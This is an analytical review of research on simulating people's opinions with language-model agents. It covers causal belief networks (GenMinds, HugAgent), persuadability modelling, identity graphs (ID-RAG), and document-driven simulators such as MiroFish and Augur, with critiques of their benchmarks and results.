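The published abstract describes current simulations as "demographics in, behavior out". A researcher gives the model an age, a job and an income, the model writes something such a person might say, and the researcher checks whether it sounds right. Li and colleagues argue that sounding right is poor evidence of a belief structure. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which it can do without any stable set of reasons.

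Li and colleagues expect this to cause problems when many agents talk to one another. In their example, agents representing rural residents, planners, coastal residents and low-income renters discuss compulsory flood insurance at a town hall. The agents all agree on one subsidy plan and justify it in general terms of equity and resilience. None of them mentions people losing their homes or their income from land. An official could easily mistake this for public agreement. The example is only an illustration, and they give no data for it.

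A single agent can fail in a similar way. According to the position paper, most models asked "What if surveillance were community-led?" rephrase their earlier stance because nothing connects that stance to the conditions it depends on.

Li and colleagues see some promise in knowledge graphs, belief graphs and reasoning layers, and cite REFLEX, Selection-Inference and Reasoning on Graphs as examples. But they object that most such structures are static, domain-specific or disconnected from live text generation, and that social simulations haven't adopted them. The first two criticisms fit Reasoning on Graphs well enough, since it never changes its graph and needs more training for each new set of relations. The third is harder to match to the examples, because all three systems use their structure to produce the answer. It makes more sense if "live" means an ongoing conversation, which none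 of the three was built for. The claim about adoption was only slightly too strong, since Chuang and colleagues had used their survey belief network to set up agents, but for nothing else.

### Inconsistent people and invented reasons

Li and colleagues want agents to have "grounded incoherence", meaning that an agent may hold contradictory views provided it can simulate how a person comes to hold them and when that person would give one up. This is their reply to the objection to their position paper that real people contradict themselves, so an agent with perfectly coherent beliefs would imitate them poorly.

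This is a reasonable aim, but a causal belief network isn't well suited to it. The network can represent mixed feelings, as when a resident is 53 percent against the cameras because the arguments nearly cancel out. But all its probabilities come from one consistent calculation, so it can't represent a contradiction. Suppose the resident is certain that the council keeps no log, agrees that cameras without a log are almost surely a threat, and still doesn't feel threatened. If the network stores the first two beliefs, it will compute a high probability that the resident feels threatened.

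Another objection is that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, so a model that does the same is only behaving like a person. Li and colleagues answer that human justifications, however imperfect, draw on memories, values and ideas about cause and effect, whereas a model's explanations aren't grounded in any of these.

If a resident makes up a reason during an interview, a graph built from that interview will record it as a cause of the resident's opinion. Removing that cause in a simulation would change the agent's stance, whereas the real resident might find another reason. Researchers can only tell made-up reasons from real causes by changing something and checking whether people respond as their graphs predict.

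### From an interview to an intervention

GenMinds has four steps:

1. **Interview.** A language model interviews someone about a topic and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. It asks things like "why do you support X?" and "what does Y influence?"
2. **Causal fragments.** The model breaks the answers into short causal chains, which Li and colleagues call motifs. One example is surveillance → crime rate → public safety. Each link has a direction, a confidence score and a sign that shows whether the cause raises or lowers the effect.
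3. **Network.** A program joins motifs that share a concept into a causal belief network for that person. Researchers can also compare networks to see which motifs many people share.
4. **Intervention.** A language model selects the variable that a proposed policy would change. The program fixes that variable with the do-operator and recalculates everything downstream, including the person's stance.

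The design responds to each of the three complaints. The network persists between conversations and can change, so it isn't static. The agent would use it while generating its answers, and would reuse motifs to move between topics. If someone has already explained their views on density and public transport, the agent could combine those motifs to estimate their view of building homes near stations. Li and colleagues expect this to work without retraining and to save tokens, but they don't test either prediction.

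They also want the program to display isolated or weakly supported concepts so that the interviewer can ask about them. This is sensible because, without follow-up questions, a missing link in a causal network looks the same as a belief that two things are unrelated.

### A closer look at the surveillance example

The position paper's worked example comes from its interviews about surveillance. Asked about public safety, one participant answers that surveillance "can reduce crime by aiding investigations with more transparency". The model turns this into the chain transparency → crime rate → public safety. Another answer, that people worry less about privacy when they know how the data is used, becomes a fragment in which transparency affects both privacy and the crime rate.

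Li and colleagues then apply do(Transparency = high) to represent a policy such as making the cameras more accountable. Privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and opposition from 0.7 to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody checked them against the participant's response to such a policy.

The example may also contain a translation error. In the first answer, surveillance reduces crime, and "transparency" seems to mean that investigators can see what happened. In the second, it means that the public knows what happens to the footage. The network merges the two meanings into one node, so in the network, making the cameras more accountable also reduces crime, a link that isn't in the quoted answers. Since opposition falls by more than privacy concern does, some of the simulated change of mind probably depends on this mistake. The graph at least lets a reader find the mistake by comparing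 each fragment with the answer that produced it.

The example doesn't really need the do-operator either. Setting a variable differs from observing it only when a cause of that variable also affects the outcome by another route, as the council's honesty did in the earlier public-log example. Neither fragment has an arrow into transparency, so the two are equivalent here. To capture the difference, the interviewer would have to ask what makes an authority transparent.

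### RECAP, a plan for testing the reasoning

The position paper also outlines a way to evaluate these agents, called RECAP (REconstructing CAusal Paths). Under RECAP, an agent should show the chain of beliefs behind its stance, represent how reasoning differs among people from different backgrounds, and revise its beliefs sensibly under a hypothetical change. RECAP is a template for building tests and has no fixed set of questions.

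Its proposed metrics are less independent than they look. "Motif alignment" compares the agent's belief graph with a person's, but annotators have to make the person's graph from what the person said. A high score may therefore mean only that the agent and the annotators interpreted the same words in the same way. "Belief coherence" rewards internal consistency, which is in some tension with the reply about grounded incoherence. "Counterfactual robustness" is probably the most informative metric. It concerns how beliefs change under an intervention, and researchers can compare those changes with what the person says when asked about the same intervention.

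### How the graph steers the interview

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this plan in *HugAgent*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. In a questionnaire, each person rated how strongly they supported a policy, from 1 to 10, and how much each of several reasons mattered to them, from 1 to 5. Participants then gave new ratings under hypothetical changes. For surveillance, these included the authorities keeping footage for only 48 hours and local boards controlling the cameras.

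Some participants then talked to a chatbot, which builds a causal belief network during the conversation. The network starts with a single node for the person's stance. Concepts from the answers become candidates, and the program promotes those that the person repeats or states confidently. The most important become "anchors". Until there are three anchors, the chatbot asks only open questions such as "Tell me more about public safety."

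After that, the chatbot chooses its next question based on gaps in the network. If an anchor has no connection to the stance, it asks how one affects the other. Otherwise it asks what influences an anchor, or how strong an existing link is. A belief graph is useful here even if no agent ever reasons with it, because it helps the interviewer notice what the person hasn't yet explained.

It can also lead the interview astray. In a sample transcript, which the appendix labels as simulated or anonymized, a participant opposes denser housing for fear of crime. The chatbot eventually asks whether small changes in "Negative Effect", a phrase the program had presumably stored as a concept, would alter support for the policy. The participant replies that it is called that because it affects people badly. The participant also remarks that policies take time, and the chatbot later asks about "Time for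 policy development". A passing remark can thus add a concept to the graph, and the questions that follow can make it look important.

An appendix gives a formula for the probability on each link from cause i to effect j:

P(v_j | v_i) = σ(w₁ × s_causal + w₂ × s_linguistic + w₃ × s_motif)

The three scores measure how explicitly the person used causal language, how confident the model is about the link, and how closely the link matches motifs from earlier interviews. The weights w control how much each score counts, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with all weights at 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the total is 2.0 and the probability is 0.88.

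This formula confuses how clearly a person states a causal link with how large they think the effect is. A resident who says "cameras definitely cut crime, but only a little" would get a high probability, even though the effect is small. The graph stores a separate number for the strength of each link, from −1 to 1, but the formula doesn't use it. If the weights and scores are never negative, the formula also can't produce a probability below 0.5.

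One probability per link also isn't enough when an effect has several causes. In the earlier example of the public log, worry had two causes and needed four probabilities, one for each combination. The motif score favours links that other people have mentioned. That could help with an ambiguous answer, but it pulls each person's graph towards the average, which the project was trying to avoid.

### What HugAgent measures

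More than 120 people took part, and 54 remained after quality checks. The benchmark has two tasks and 1,742 items on healthcare, surveillance and zoning (rules about what people can build where).

In the 356 items about current beliefs, a model reads part of someone's interview and predicts whether they think a factor raises or lowers support for the policy. For example, it might predict whether the person thinks more accurate technology would increase support for surveillance cameras. A language model, using a prompt given in the appendix, selects such questions from the transcript and infers the correct answer from the person's reply. Translation error could therefore affect the answer key as well as the predictions.

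In the 1,386 items about updates, the model predicts the ratings someone gave after a hypothetical change. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale.

To estimate how predictable people are, Li and colleagues asked participants to answer again after two weeks. Eighteen did, and the researchers kept 13 after checking that their demographic details were consistent. The first row of the table comes from those 13 people. Average error is on a five-point scale.

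| System | Current beliefs (%) | Updates (%) | Average error on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 1.18 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 67.6 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73.4 | 67.1 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 63.1 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2 | 59.0 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, full interview plus retrieval | 77.6 | 60.0 | 1.39 |
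| Qwen2.5-32B, Generative Agents | 76.2 | 58.2 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, retrieved answers only | 75.5 | 51.9 | 1.57 |
| Most common answer | 65.8 | 58.2 | 2.54 |
| Random guess | 51.9 | 43.1 | 1.88 |

The tests also covered GPT-5-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-max, Qwen-plus and Qwen2.5-7B. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what the latest models can do. Among the models tested, greater general ability made surprisingly little difference to scores on current beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B scored as well as the 32-billion-parameter version, and GPT-5.1 scored below both.

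The best system came within about seven points of the human retest on current beliefs. With so few participants, the margins of error overlap, and Li and colleagues don't claim a clear difference. On belief updates, the gap is 17 points and the margins don't overlap. A model could in principle beat the retest, even though it is called a "ceiling". If someone wavers between 6 and 8, their two answers may differ by 2, while a model that always predicts 7 stays within 1 of both.

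The tolerance inflates the update scores. When only an exact match counts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from 68.6 to 27.4 percent, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores less than 36 percent. All the systems were also better at predicting people's new stances than at predicting how much each reason would matter to them, which is what a causal belief network is supposed to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.1 percent on stances and 67.4 percent on reasons.

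Several systems barely beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. The table's figures for that rule seem inconsistent, though. If 58 percent of its guesses are within one point on a five-point scale, the average error can't be much above 2.2, yet the table gives 2.54. The two figures may come from different calculations. A rule that repeats each person's earlier rating would be a more useful comparison, but the results don't include one. Without it, it's hard to tell how much of the update score reflects an ability to predict change.

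Neither retrieval nor the Generative Agents scaffold helped much, but the test used a very reduced version of Generative Agents. Qwen2.5-32B read the interview and wrote three high-level reflections, which the researchers added to the prompt. The result is weak evidence about the full design, in which a character builds up a memory stream as it goes about its simulated life.

### Another person's interview, or another topic

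Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were using what they read about the person. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B only demographics, then someone else's interview on the same topic, and then the right person's interview on a different topic. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| What the model read | GPT-4o, current beliefs | GPT-4o, updates | Qwen, current beliefs | Qwen, updates |
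|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5 | 39.8 | 50.9 | 32.1 |
| Another person, same topic | 54.5 | 39.3 | 60.4 | 38.2 |
| Same person, different topic | 58.6 | 44.6 | 55.8 | 33.1 |
| Same person, same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 | 77.2 | 59.0 |

Giving GPT-4o the person's own interview on the topic being tested raised its score by 16 points on current beliefs and 23 on belief updates. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the interview came from someone else or covered another topic. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic and have no consistent picture of how the person reasons.

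The test can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. The context for the right topic includes survey answers as well as the interview, so part of the gain may come from seeing the person's earlier ratings. We also don't know how much anyone could predict about a person's views on zoning from an interview about surveillance. The 13 people who returned answered about the same topics, so their scores aren't an upper limit for the harder task of predicting views on one topic from an interview about another.

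The researchers give some evidence that people's values carry over from one topic to another. One participant opposed denser housing because it might bring crime and supported street cameras because they might prevent it. The same person disliked redistribution in both healthcare and housing. Li and colleagues report that, for each of four participants, GPT-4o did best with an interview on the same topic, next best with one on another topic, and worst with no interview. However, their table contains ties. For one of the four, GPT-4o predicted 30 percent of updates correctly both with an interview on another topic and with no interview.

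GenMinds should have an advantage here if its motifs work as intended. An agent could take "crime reduces safety, and safety matters most to me" from a conversation about housing and apply it to a question about cameras. HugAgent has the data to test this, since many participants answered questions on more than one topic.

Using the full interview instead of five question-and-answer pairs raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, although with a wide margin of error, and changed accuracy on updates by no more than one point. In a smaller test with 23 people on the topic of surveillance, most of the useful information was in the first seven answers. Replacing everything after those answers with unrelated chat about the weather did not lower accuracy, but removing the first seven lowered it sharply.

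The decisive reasons are difficult to select, which weakens the case for a graph that keeps only those. A search that picked five answers by matching words reduced accuracy on updates from 59.0 to 51.9 percent, and one that compared meanings only restored it to 59.2 percent.

### Failing to notice a change of mind

To find out why updates were hard, Li and colleagues separately measured whether a model correctly predicted that a person's stance would change and whether it got the direction right. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a change occurred 49 percent of the time. When the stance did change and the model predicted a change, it got the direction right 89 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-32B scored 33 and 84 percent on the same measures. The models usually erred by predicting no change when the person's stance had changed.

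This gives some support to the position paper's claim that models restate earlier views when conditions change. The strength of the bias varies by topic. LLaMA 3.3 70B detected changes correctly 68 percent of the time on healthcare, but only 54 percent on surveillance and 53 percent on zoning. The people who took the retest scored between 80 and 90 percent.

The benchmark's combined score for direction partly hides the problem:

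directional score = 0.3 × change detection + 0.7 × direction when both changed

A model that rarely predicts a change has to get the direction right in only a few cases, probably the easy ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest directional score, 83.3, but detected changes on healthcare only 38 percent of the time. The samples also seem small. The change-detection percentages are consistent with 47 predictions for healthcare, 24 for surveillance and 21 for zoning, so a few answers could move them by several points.

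A causal belief network could easily make the opposite mistake and change stances too readily. Intervening on a variable will usually shift a stance at least slightly if any path connects the two, but many people don't change their stance at all. An agent that reasons with such a network would therefore need some rule for ignoring small effects, or the simulated public would respond to every announcement.

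These updates are also hypothetical, since participants reported what they thought their view would be if, for instance, household healthcare costs fell by $3,000 a year. If someone lived through that change, their opinion might change differently, perhaps because they hardly noticed the savings.

### The agent that HugAgent didn't test

The causal network determines which questions the interviewer asks, but it is not used to make the predictions. The main comparison covers plain models, retrieval and the reduced version of Generative Agents, and no result, even in the appendices, comes from an agent that reasons with a belief graph.

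The plan for HugAgent evidently included a graph-based test. According to the appendix on surveillance, the survey should show whether a Bayesian network combined with a language model simulates people more faithfully than a persona prompt. Another appendix describes the benchmark as a test of reconstructing a person's causal network, with scores for its nodes, edges and motifs. The reported scores cover neither the comparison nor the reconstruction, so HugAgent documents a weakness that GenMinds might fix but gives no evidence that GenMinds fixes it.

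The choice of participants would also favour a graph-based agent. Li and colleagues removed people whose interviews produced fewer than five distinct concepts, along with those who gave very short or repetitive answers. This makes sense for a dataset about reasoning, but it excludes people who hold an opinion without many reasons for it, whom a simulated public would need to include.

Interview participants received more than $8,350 in total, or about $155 for each of the 54 people in the final dataset. At that rate, a simulated town of 1,000 distinct residents would cost about $155,000 in payments alone. Li and colleagues suggest using demographics to estimate each group's common motifs, so that researchers wouldn't have to interview everyone. That would be much cheaper, but it risks bringing back the "demographics in" approach that the position paper criticizes.

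### A simulated listener with a belief network

A later experiment did test agents that calculate their opinions with a belief network. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each GPT-5 message. These ratings record how opinions change during a conversation, whereas HugAgent participants imagine a change.

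The researchers then built simulated listeners. Each has a small Bayesian network for the claim under discussion, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits the persuader's message into arguments and identifies the beliefs or links each one addresses. A program adjusts the probabilities slightly, giving more weight to the kind of argument the listener responds to, whether logic, emotion or authority. The language model writes a reply based on the updated network.

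Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how human the listeners seemed in 50 conversations of each kind. They gave it both the text and the changes in belief.

| Listener | Human-likeness (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Belief network with calculated updates | 81.3 |
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 |
| Language model with the network described in its prompt | 64.2 |

Describing the network in the prompt didn't help at all, which is the clearest evidence so far that a structure can matter more when it controls an agent's beliefs than when it only adds context. But the successful listener also split messages into arguments and had a set response to each kind of rhetoric, so the network may not account for all of its success. The judge was a language model, and its ratings measure how human a conversation seems, not whether a listener would change its mind when a particular person would.

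Each claim has its own network, so two listeners discussing the same claim share the same structure but differ in their starting beliefs and their response to rhetoric. GenMinds would give each person a different structure based on what they said, so its central idea remains untested even here.

Of the 84 real participants, 44 barely moved, while the other 40 tended to shift early and then drift partway back. Plain language models were too easy to persuade. When the persuader was deliberately naive, the plain listener moved 0.076 towards the persuader's position on a scale from 0 to 1, while the listener with a network moved 0.069 away. Moore and colleagues found that the choice of listener also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders, so a simulation with the wrong kind of listener could misidentify the most persuasive model.

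## Knowledge graphs in simulated elections and public debates: ID-RAG and MiroFish

Moore and colleagues' simulated listeners each discussed one claim with one persuader. Two other systems use knowledge graphs in simulations of whole societies. ID-RAG gives a character a graph of its own beliefs and values, which a program consults before the character acts. MiroFish builds a graph of the people and organizations mentioned in documents, then turns those people and organizations into agents that argue on simulated social media.

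### A separate place for identity

In Smallville, a character's opinions were stored in the same memory stream as everyday events like eating breakfast. Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue in *ID-RAG* that this leads to identity drift. As trivial recent memories pile up, they crowd out the ones that define the character, who then becomes too easily influenced by others. Isabella's new interest in English literature looks like an example.

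ID-RAG, short for Identity Retrieval-Augmented Generation, keeps these defining facts in a separate knowledge graph called a Chronicle. Its nodes are beliefs, traits, values, preferences and goals. Suppose a voter asks Alice, a conservative candidate for mayor, whether the town should buy driverless buses. One turn then goes like this:

1. The program records the question as a new observation.
2. It retrieves the most relevant memories from Alice's memory stream.
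3. It combines the question and the memories into a working memory, which is a draft of the prompt.
4. A language model reads the draft and decides what to look up about Alice. For a question about technology, its instructions favour Alice's beliefs and preferred way of adopting technology. They also tell it always to ask for Alice's profession and politics.
5. The program searches the graph for triples with those relations. One of them is (Alice, is_politically, Conservative).
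6. A template turns each triple into a sentence, here "Alice is politically Conservative", and the program adds the sentences to the prompt.
7. The model writes what Alice says or does.
8. The program can add new beliefs or experiences to the graph before the next turn.

Platnick and colleagues built the first seven steps but not the eighth, so the graphs in their tests never changed. They also left for future work a gate that would block any action that contradicts the graph. Without the gate, the graph only supplies context, and the model can still have Alice make a promise that contradicts it.

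The fourth step is also specific to the simulation's subject. The model's instructions list relations such as years of experience and preferred planning approach, and they include rules for questions about pollution, technology, tradition and the economy. A simulation about healthcare would need different instructions.

### An election day in Riverbend

The tests ran in Concordia, a Google DeepMind simulator modeled on tabletop role-playing games. Agents describe in ordinary English what they are trying to do. Another agent, the Game Master, interprets each attempt, decides what happens given the state of the simulated world, and describes the result to the agents.

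Platnick and colleagues adapted one of Concordia's existing scenarios, an election in the fictional town of Riverbend. Alice wants to protect the town's heritage and change things slowly, while Bob wants rapid modernization. Charlie spreads disinformation about Alice, and Dorothy and Ellen are voters. The simulation has seven one-hour steps.

Only the two candidates have graphs, which the researchers wrote by hand. Alice's has 17 nodes and 16 edges, and Bob's has 16 nodes and 15 edges. Those numbers fit a star, with the candidate in the middle and one fact at the end of each edge. And all the relations the program can look up describe the candidate. So the graphs probably have no edges between beliefs, which would make them little more than lists. Such a graph could record that Alice values historical preservation and opposes large modernization projects, but not that the first is a reason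 for the second.

The researchers compared three ways of telling a candidate who they are:

- In the baseline, which follows Generative Agents, the model writes a new self-description at every step from the candidate's memories.
- With full retrieval, the program puts the entire Chronicle into the prompt, as a paragraph of plain English.
- With ID-RAG, the program adds only the facts it has looked up for the current situation.

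All three versions start from the same background memories, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the Chronicles. The researchers ran each version four times with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Remembering and staying in character

At every step, each candidate answered 20 questions about themselves, such as what their profession is and how they view the role of technology in cities. A program scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the correct one. The identity recall score is the average of these similarities, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58 percent of the answers were right.

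The baseline scored about 0.56 with GPT-4o, 0.53 with GPT-4o mini and 0.51 with Qwen, and the scores for the two GPT models fell over the day. By the fourth step, ID-RAG scored higher with all three models. The gains were largest with GPT-4o mini. At the seventh step, ID-RAG raised Alice's score from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60.

These gains are modest, given that agents with ID-RAG could query their Chronicle during the quiz and the correct answers come from the Chronicle. Wrong answers can also score well. Alice has 20 years of experience and Bob has 15, but if Alice answered "I have 15 years of experience", she would probably score quite well because the sentence is nearly the same as the correct answer.

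For a second measure, GPT-4.1 read the candidate's full Chronicle and rated how well each action fitted it, from 1 (contradicts it) to 10 (fits it perfectly). With both GPT models, Alice's actions fitted better with ID-RAG than in the baseline, and better still with full retrieval. For Bob, Platnick and colleagues report only that full retrieval beat the baseline after the first few steps. They note that Bob tended to score lower than Alice, partly because the election focused on environmental issues and Bob's Chronicle puts modernization ahead of the environment.

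Qwen's agents scored about 9 out of 10 in every version, including the baseline, but they had mostly become stuck in repetitive conversations. Platnick and colleagues rightly set this result aside. It still shows a weakness in the measure, because an agent can score well while doing almost nothing.

The third result is the time a simulation took to finish. Platnick and colleagues call this convergence, though it has nothing to do with opinions converging. The table gives average minutes:

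| Model | Baseline | ID-RAG | Full retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about 103 | about 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 524 | 218 | 409 |

ID-RAG cut the time by 19 percent with GPT-4o and 58 percent with GPT-4o mini. Platnick and colleagues attribute this to fewer circular conversations, which can continue until the Game Master steps in. That seems plausible, but the measured time also includes OpenAI's server response times, and each figure averages only four runs.

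Full retrieval keeps a whole paragraph about the character in the prompt. With GPT-4o, this saved twice as much time as ID-RAG did. Selecting facts helped only GPT-4o mini, perhaps because the full paragraph distracted it. So most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the character's description in the prompt, which doesn't require a graph. Selection would matter more with a Chronicle of thousands of facts, though current models can also handle far more text than the three tested.

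### A candidate who can't be persuaded

Both identity measures compare the candidates with their starting Chronicles. If Dorothy persuaded Alice with a good argument for driverless buses, both scores could fall, just as they would if Alice had forgotten who she was. An agent that ignored every argument would score very well. A designer may want that from a customer-service persona, but an election simulation needs at least some agents that can change their minds.

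Alice and Bob are also invented, so neither score shows whether an agent resembles a real person. Platnick and colleagues eventually want to build Chronicles from a real person's digital records, but they wrote these two by hand because time was short and such data is hard to collect and clean. They also didn't measure how the graphs affected the society as a whole, for instance whether Charlie's disinformation spread less or the voters chose differently.

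### MiroFish: from news articles to a simulated argument

In MiroFish, the graph describes the situation, and the system generates the agents from it. TMTPost's *AI Product, Developed by a Chinese Young Prodigy* reports that Guo Hangjiang built MiroFish while an undergraduate in China. Its documentation calls it an engine for "Predicting Anything". Users upload documents, describe in ordinary language what they want to predict, and receive a report, after which they can question the agents.

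Kale's *We Fed 34 News Articles Into an AI Prediction Engine* describes a complete MiroFish run from March 2026, when Iran was restricting passage through the Strait of Hormuz and India was negotiating safe passage for its tankers one ship at a time. Kale gave MiroFish 34 articles and asked whether this arrangement would hold for the next 30 days, how public opinion would develop, and how rising oil prices would affect India.

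1. A language model read the articles and chose ten types of entity, such as government official, media outlet and shipping company. It also chose six relations, including "reports on" and "engages with". This took about 12 seconds.
2. The program cut the text into 301 pieces, and Zep built the knowledge graph from them. This took about 20 minutes.
3. MiroFish generated 56 agents from the graph. They included NBC News, the German foreign minister, port authorities and energy companies. Each received a persona, political leanings and the part of the graph that concerned it.
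4. The agents posted, replied and voted on imitations of Twitter and Reddit for 40 rounds, each standing for 18 hours. The engine for this step is OASIS, an open-source simulator of social media.
5. A reporting agent analysed the activity, interviewed ten of the agents and wrote the forecast.

The agents took 570 actions over the whole simulated month, or about ten each. The number of agents in a run depends on how many entities the documents contain, so reaching the thousands that MiroFish's documentation advertises would require documents with many more entities.

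This way of choosing agents is a problem for predicting public opinion because people and organizations get an agent when journalists mention them. News about tankers mentions ministers and ports far more often than households that cook with gas, so the agents represent those in the news more than the public. A survey researcher would draw a sample from the population, as Chuang and colleagues did with their survey respondents.

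Kale found the graph useful because it highlighted Indonesia's comments on the dispute, which were scattered across several articles and easy to miss. The forecast was much less useful. It concluded that the shipping arrangement worked in the short term but was fragile, and that oil prices could rise if tensions did. When Kale asked how far prices would move, the system replied that the report contained no specific prediction. Kale runs a news-analysis service and preferred its summary of the same articles, so this verdict isn't neutral. Still, the forecast can't be checked, because it allows for the arrangement either holding or failing.

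### Popular, and mostly unchecked

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates MiroFish's code repository to 26 November 2025. TMTPost reports that the project reached the top of GitHub's global trending list on 7 March 2026, by which time Chen Tianqiao, the founder of the Chinese company Shanda Group, had invested 30 million yuan (about $4.3 million) in it. The website Mythos lists 49,300 stars (bookmarks) and 7,200 forks (copies of the code) for April. These counts show that many developers noticed MiroFish, but not how many people run it or whether anyone uses it to make decisions.

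MiroFish's documentation gives no accuracy figures. One of its two demonstrations simulates public opinion about Wuhan University. The other uses the first 80 chapters of the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* to predict its lost ending, so there is no original to score the prediction against.

In June 2026, the developer zzvimercm complained in *A local rig to test if AI social simulation predicts reality* that nobody publishes how often such engines are right. In the post's small experiment, a single model call predicted 84 percent of the public's objections, and a simple group of agents predicted 71 percent. The group was better at predicting whether the reaction would be positive or negative, scoring 64 percent to the single call's 52 percent. However, the experiment used only five cases, all invented, and the group was a crude stand-in for MiroFish, as the developer points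 out.

WPP's *MiroFish*, a trial by the advertising group's research arm, compared a MiroFish forecast with the actual outcome. WPP planned to test predictions of the American stock market on several mornings in May 2026, but technical problems left only one usable day, 14 May. About 25 agents debated a summary of the previous day's prices and news, then predicted that the S&P 500 index would fall. It rose by 0.77 percent. MiroFish also had to predict the day's five biggest gainers. It chose five of the largest technology companies, and none of them was correct.

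A single call to a language model with the same information made the same wrong prediction about the index and also identified none of the five gainers. WPP concludes that the agents added complexity but no information. One day can't support much of a conclusion, since a random guess would get the direction right half the time. According to WPP's description of the setup, the single call also used a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than MiroFish did (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), although WPP says elsewhere that the models were the same.

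The stock market may be an unfair test of MiroFish, which is meant to predict how people react to news. No published test appears to have scored it on a series of real public reactions, so its forecasts have no track record yet.

### Fifty decisions with known outcomes

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a similar system from PayPal that has had a larger test. It also turns documents into a knowledge graph, the graph into personas, and the personas' simulated posts into a report. The system is meant to predict how people will react to a new product or policy. The report recommends one of five actions: ship the change, revise it, delay it, apply different rules to different groups, or keep it and add safeguards.

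Khedar and colleagues collected 50 real decisions, ten for each action, and checked what each organization eventually did. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The complete system was right 40 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, 36 percent with GPT-5.2, and only 14 percent when it used different models for different stages. It recommended safeguards far too often, in 62 to 80 percent of cases.

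Khedar and colleagues attribute the problem to each generated stage building on another. However, the same two models scored only 44 and 38 percent when they wrote just the final verdict from prepared material. Adding definitions of the five actions to that prompt raised their scores to 68 and 66 percent, so much of the problem was probably that the models had not been told what the actions meant.

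To isolate the simulation, the researchers gave four models the title of each decision, either alone or with the personas and their posts. Both versions included the definitions. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | Title only | Title and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48 | 50 |

The average gain was 5.5 points. The researchers had committed in advance to counting the simulation as helpful only if the gain reached 6 points, so they report a null result. Almost all of the gain comes from GPT-5.2, and even that may have little to do with the simulated conversations, because the personas and posts also carry details from the original documents that the title-only version lacked. A fairer control would have given the models the documents without the simulation.

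The titles may also have revealed some answers. In the published list of cases, all ten decisions with the correct answer "delay" have a form of the word "postpone" in their titles, as in "Apple AirPods — Postpone the October Retail Launch". If the models saw the titles in that form, they could have answered those ten cases with little or no prediction. Many of the cases are well known, and all date from 2015 to 2024, so the models may also have recalled the outcomes from their training data.

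Khedar and colleagues are more positive about the simulated reactions themselves. For 16 cases, they found records of what the public had said at the time. According to four models acting as judges, the simulation had anticipated between 67 and 90 percent of the public's concerns. Memory could help here too, and the researchers didn't count how many concerns the simulation raised that nobody had, which matters because a long enough list will include most of the real ones. The simulation correctly predicted whether the public would be for or against a change in 69 to 75 percent of cases, but always predicting opposition would have been correct in 69 percent.

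### Where a change of mind would have to come from

ID-RAG's graph defines an agent's identity, while MiroFish's defines the setting in which agents act. The resident's street-camera interview would go differently in each system.

ID-RAG would store the resident's opposition to the cameras as another plain triple, without its strength or its reasons. Even if the model had the resident drop this opposition after the council published a log, the Chronicle would still contain the triple an hour later. Building the missing eighth step would let a program replace the triple, but Platnick and colleagues give no rule for when it should. They mention only that the program could score possible updates by importance and confidence.

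With MiroFish, a set of local news articles about the cameras would produce agents for the council, the police and perhaps a privacy group. The resident would get an agent only if an article named them, and the model would largely make up that agent's opinions. MiroFish's graph changes as the simulation runs, because the agents' memories in Zep are updated, but Zep would record a change of mind only after the language model had produced it.

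Augur comes closer to a rule. Each persona has a stance s and a general bias b, both between −1 and 1. The expected tone of its next post is

E[tone] = (1 − λ)(s + b) + λ × (average tone of the thread so far)

with the result kept between −1 and 1. The number λ sets how much the persona conforms, and Augur uses the formula as a cue for the language model. Take a persona with a stance of −0.4, a bias of −0.1 and a λ of 0.3. In an angry thread with an average tone of −0.9, its next post should come out at about −0.62. In a friendly thread with an average of 0.5, it should come out at −0.20. What the other posts argue makes no difference to either number, and the persona's stance is −0.4 before and after both conversations.

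## Computing belief change outside the language model: Belief Engine and Bayesian Chronicle Agents

Neither ID-RAG nor Augur has a rule for changing an agent's stance. Two systems from 2026 add one through a belief layer, which stores the stance as a number outside the language model. The model still reads and writes the remarks, but a formula determines how much each remark changes the stance. Both systems draw on opinion dynamics, a field that has represented people's opinions as numbers since the 1950s.

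### Averaging and stubbornness

In the best-known model of opinion dynamics, people repeatedly average the opinions they hear. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized it in 1974. Call person j's opinion x_j, and let w_ij be the weight that person i gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, person i's opinion becomes

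x_i (new) = Σ_j w_ij × x_j

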